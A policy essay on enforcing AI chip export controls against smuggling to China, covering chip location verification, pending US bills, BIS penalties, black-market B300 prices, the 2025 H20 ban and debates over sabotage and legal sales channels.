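Location verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a coded question from a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. A chip in Shenzhen therefore couldn't pass for one in Malaysia unless somebody had extracted its secret keys and copied them to a device there.

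Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell nearby warehouses apart. Smugglers could also disconnect a chip from the internet, which would raise suspicion but leave inspectors to find the chip by other means.

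Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require newer AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its free location software, but gave no date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers about 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the world's stock.

Nvidia's trade association opposed the Chip Security Act in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is second-hand, but the November announcement makes it easy to believe.

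The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version the House committee passed lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, gives it up to a year to act, and calls for "periodic" audits. If owners know when an audit is coming, they can move chips in or out beforehand. Under some versions of the requirement, a company could also comply just by stating where its chips are, even if it was smuggling them.

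A more powerful tool would be a chip that stops working without regular permission. In one design Ansari describes, a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such hardware would take 18 months to four years, and that spreading it widely would take another four years. If the work began now, the hardware would be useful in roughly 2032 to 2034. The millions of chips already sold would not have it, and few governments would want another country to be able to switch off their computers.

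### Checking who uses them

Until last month, American law let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the site will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Some businesses have 90 days to comply with parts of it.

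The rule defines "large" by a performance score equivalent to about 760 H100s. A customer who stayed just below that limit could still exceed 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed ban threshold, in less than six weeks and reach 10^25 in about a year. A developer could get there sooner by renting from several data centres, so the rule depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers really are.

Banks already make identity checks of this kind. A cloud company would ask who owns the customer, who runs it and what it intends to do. Ansari considers this straightforward for one company but much harder across many, because a customer refused by one can go to another. Cloud companies would have to share at least some information about large customers. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let American cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily,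 according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

Licences for developers would reach the companies that governments already know about. Even those companies could stay below a threshold for training compute by adapting an existing model, training a model on a larger one's outputs, enlarging a model after its initial training, or using more compute when the model runs. A regulator could close some of these gaps by basing licences on what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it, but it would have to find the model before it could test it.

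### Punishing offenders

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency responsible for export controls, is small for its job. Gerut reports that Congress recently gave it an extra $44 million, and that the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. That would double the workforce, which implies BIS now has roughly 540 positions. Besides AI chips, its staff cover everything from microcontrollers in Russian missiles to chip-design software.

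In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China, but little of that was for AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million for shipping chip-making equipment through a Korean subsidiary, and Cadence paid the agency $95 million over design software. Those two cases make up more than four-fifths of the total.

At most about $73 million in penalties was left for everything else, including AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smugglers took roughly $9 billion of AI chips to China in 2025, so AI-chip penalties were probably less than 1 percent of the value of the trade. The figure should rise as courts finish the larger cases, which often take years. The Supermicro case has so far produced one guilty plea and no trial, so it is too early to judge whether long sentences will deter others.

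The House committee argues that companies treat civil fines as a cost of doing business because the law caps them. The maximum is normally twice the value of the goods, which is what Applied Materials paid. If investigators discovered a quarter of all illegal shipments and imposed the maximum fine every time, the average fine per illegal shipment would be half the value of the goods. That would ruin an ordinary exporter with a 10 percent profit margin, but it would not discourage a smuggler who could sell a server for five times what it cost.

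The committee wants to raise penalties and make chief executives personally certify high-risk applications. These measures might persuade large companies to check their customers more carefully, since their executives have much to lose. They would have less effect on a shell company that closes after one shipment.

A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips produce. For a fine as large as Applied Materials', an informant would receive between $25 million and $76 million, enough to make up for a lost career. But smugglers with no assets and governments don't pay fines. Informants who expose a state's secret project would need a reward from public funds and a safe place for their families to live.

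### Other governments' police

American investigators can't arrest people in Shenzhen, so they depend on the countries the chips pass through. In February 2025 police in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, three of whom were charged with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers were going. In June Taiwan began requiring permits for exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip maker. In July Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips.

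These measures gave local officials new reasons to stop a shipment, but there is little sign that they had an immediate effect. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro group moved $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025, a few weeks after the Singapore raids. Smugglers could choose another route, and some of the alleged buyers were in Thailand.

Trade pressure can make more countries cooperate. The MATCH Act would give American allies 150 days to match American controls on chip-making equipment, and would require ASML and other foreign companies to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. The machines need constant maintenance, so the permission rule could affect factories that already have them. The United States can apply this pressure because the machines contain American technology. The allies would bear much of the cost, since ASML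 expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

None of this gives inspectors free access to China. Visits there to check on exported equipment need official permission, can take months to arrange and happen under escort, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted by the House committee. If China signed an AI agreement, inspectors would need much better access. If it refused, other governments would have to choose between accepting its projects and applying more pressure.

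### Sabotage and attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain an overwhelming lead in AI. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. The threat is meant to stop governments from trying, and it could deter a state, which fines and prison sentences cannot do.

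A successful attack on 100,000 H100s would destroy about $3 billion of hardware. If controls on new chips were working, the owner would struggle to replace the chips, which might delay the project for years. But the attack would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, and the researchers could start again. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secretive effort to enrich uranium.

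Attackers can choose the wrong target, as in the 1991 bombing of an Iraqi baby-milk plant. In the previous section's example, about half of the suspicious sites would be innocent even after two independent tests. That is accurate enough to justify an inspection, but nowhere near enough for a missile strike.

The greatest danger of sabotage is retaliation. A nuclear-armed government might interpret an attack on a military data centre as the start of a war, particularly if the same computers helped it detect incoming missiles. Supporters of sabotage can reply that a government would attack anyway if it were convinced that a project threatened its survival, so it is safer for everyone to know the rules beforehand. This is a reasonable argument for agreeing on warnings and inspections, but a much weaker one for making attacks easier, because a government that is certain of a threat can still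 be mistaken.

### Did crackdowns make chips harder to get?

Arrests and new rules show that enforcers have been active, but prices are better evidence of whether they made a difference. The best-documented product is a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, from the Blackwell family. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the server's price in China more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan. The April and June prices come from 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), the November price from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026), and the December price from 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026).

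| Date | Asking price in China | Compared with US price |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About $550,000 | Not reported |
| April 2026 | Nearly $1 million | Not reported |
| June 2026 | Over $1.1 million | About 2.8 times |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 times |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | Not reported |

The price in China roughly tripled between June and November. Part of the increase was unrelated to smuggling, because the figures imply that the American price also rose, from about $400,000 to about $600,000. The mark-up in China still doubled, and is now far above the one and a half to two times that Epoch AI reported in April.

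At $3 million a server, each H100-equivalent costs about $150,000, so a project with 10,000 of them would cost $1.5 billion instead of $300 million. A start-up or a criminal group could not pay that, but a large state could.

The timing suggests that enforcement contributed to the higher prices. American prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March, the Commerce Department tightened its guidance on foreign subsidiaries before the June figures, and the remote-access rule came in November. But *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links the June increase to a customs freeze as well as the crackdown, and Chinese demand for computing power was also growing. The figures are also asking prices from different sellers, not records of completed sales.

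Rents allow a better comparison. The cost of renting B300s in China rose by nearly 10 percent after mid-November. In the United States, it fell by about 7 percent between October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A worldwide shortage would have raised rents in both countries, so the difference suggests a cause specific to China, most likely the new rule, though the data cover only a few weeks.

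Higher prices don't measure how many chips are still getting through. Dealers in Shenzhen say they have run out of B300s and can offer only older models. Yet the reseller GPU Mart said the remote-access rule had led to a surge in B300 sales, and thousands were reportedly on offer (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). This may be because data centres outside China were selling chips they could no longer rent to Chinese customers. If those chips ended up in China, the rule would have replaced lawful renting with smuggling.

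Buyers have also settled for worse chips. In June, some Chinese companies were adapting gaming chips for AI, while servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. This is a success for enforcement if the aim is to slow the best-funded laboratories, because older chips use more electricity and space for the same work. Enforcement does less to prevent small projects, which can manage with old hardware.

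The high prices also make smuggling more profitable. A smuggler who buys servers for $600,000 each and sells them for $3 million each could lose four out of every five and still recover the cost of the hardware. "The money is just too good," the head of a company that monitors the trade told Gerut. Such mark-ups should attract new smugglers, so stricter policing might have to continue for years just to keep supply at its current level.

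### The H20 ban

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and in July it relented. Chinese companies had legally bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s by then, with a combined computing capacity equal to about 220,000 H100s. The brief ban is a natural experiment that lets researchers compare what happened before, during and after it. If losing a legal chip drives customers to smugglers, smuggling should have risen in April and fallen in July.

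The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in AI chips reached China illegally during the three months of the US ban. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, with the combined computing capacity of 44,000 H100s. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall when the United States lifted the ban.

If China had imported its H20s evenly over a year, it would have lost the capacity of 55,000 H100s in three months without them. The smuggled chips could therefore have replaced up to four-fifths of that capacity. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have bought any of the smuggled chips without the ban.

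This assumption is almost certainly wrong. Nvidia's Blackwell chips became available in the same months, and Epoch AI assumes that they made up more than half of the smuggled total. A laboratory looking for the newest chips would have been interested in Blackwells even if H20s had still been on sale. Also, no similar count exists for the three months before the ban, so nobody can calculate how much smuggling increased.

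What happened afterwards is just as unclear. China soon restricted H20 imports itself, so the legal supply never fully came back. Buyers may have stopped calling smugglers in July because they expected to get H20s, and started again when the chips didn't arrive. Epoch AI doesn't know whether grey-market sales recovered. Journalists probably also paid more attention to smuggling during the ban than before or after it.

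The episode is consistent with some customers choosing a legal chip over a smuggled one, but it cannot show how many would. To estimate that, researchers would need monthly sales figures from the same group of dealers throughout 2025, which those dealers have little reason to share.

### Objections to stricter enforcement

Identity checks and tracking would collect information about everyone who rents or buys AI chips, though most of them are doing nothing wrong. Supporters reply that the checks can be narrow. A location test needs to reveal only roughly where a chip is, and Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies would count the hours customers use without looking at their data or code. These limits are worth writing into law, because a government could also use a system built to find smugglers to watch its critics. Customers abroad may not believe any promises about how such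 a system would be used. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained tracking and shutdown functions.

The direct costs of tracking look modest compared with the price of the chips. The larger burden comes from delays, paperwork and lost sales. Compliance is harder for a university that needs 20 chips and has no compliance department than for a company that buys 20,000 and can easily hire one. Exempting small purchases would help the university, but it would also help a smuggler willing to place many small orders.

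Opponents of export controls also argue that the controls encourage China to build its own chips, and evidence for this is growing. According to 方, Reuters reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun shifting their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers. The House committee notes that China's chip factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic companies in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier.

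The committee replies that China set out in 2015 to become self-sufficient, long before the chip controls, and still can't make the most advanced chips in large numbers. It attributes this failure to the restriction on ASML's best machines, in place since 2019. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The controls have probably slowed China's chip industry by denying it equipment, while also guaranteeing it customers. The net effect over ten years is uncertain.

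The growth of Chinese chip-making is also a disadvantage for a future AI agreement, because American companies have no sales records for Chinese chips and American location servers can't check where they are. If China joined the agreement, its government could register the chips. Otherwise, the United States would have lost much of its influence over how many chips China has.

Critics also say that enforcement is selective. Prosecutors have charged individuals in the Supermicro case but not the company, and Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed for months after American officials began investigating it. Companies can fairly answer that a supplier may be the victim of a fraud, and the fines for Applied Materials and Cadence show that large American firms don't always escape punishment. The government's frequent policy reversals are harder to defend. It banned H20 sales to China and then allowed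 them, and President Trump has suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years. Smugglers might reasonably conclude from these reversals that the offence isn't very serious.

### Would a legal channel work better?

Governments could also reduce smuggling by offering customers a supervised, legal alternative. The United States tried this in January 2026, when it began reviewing applications for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The conditions include limits on volume, checks on customers and remote users, and independent testing of the chips in the United States. Early reports suggested that more than 400,000 H200s could go to leading Chinese companies.

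That would have been a major test of the idea, but only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November, mainly because Beijing held up the imports. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence. Black-market prices rose throughout this period, but that proves very little about legal channels because so few chips came through this one.

If all 400,000 chips had arrived, they would have provided almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2025. The American government would have known who bought them, and smugglers would have lost customers, but China could have ended up with more computing power. A legal channel therefore makes sense if the main goal is to know who has the chips, but much less sense if the goal is to limit how many there are.

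Supervised renting can do some of both. The customer never owns the chips, and the cloud company can cut off access if the work turns out to be illegal. Before November, many Chinese companies rented chips abroad with almost no supervision. The new rule requires a licence for large-scale renting, and the government has not yet shown how many it will grant. If it refuses nearly everyone, it will close one of the few lawful alternatives to smuggling. If it approves customers who accept monitoring, it could learn more about what they are training than it would from tracking chips alone.

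Under a ban on frontier training, a supervised legal service could provide computing power to universities, hospitals and most businesses, which don't want to build a banned model. Police could then concentrate on the smaller group of buyers who had turned down this service even though it was cheaper, and would have good reason to ask why. The service would not attract a government or laboratory determined to train beyond the limit.
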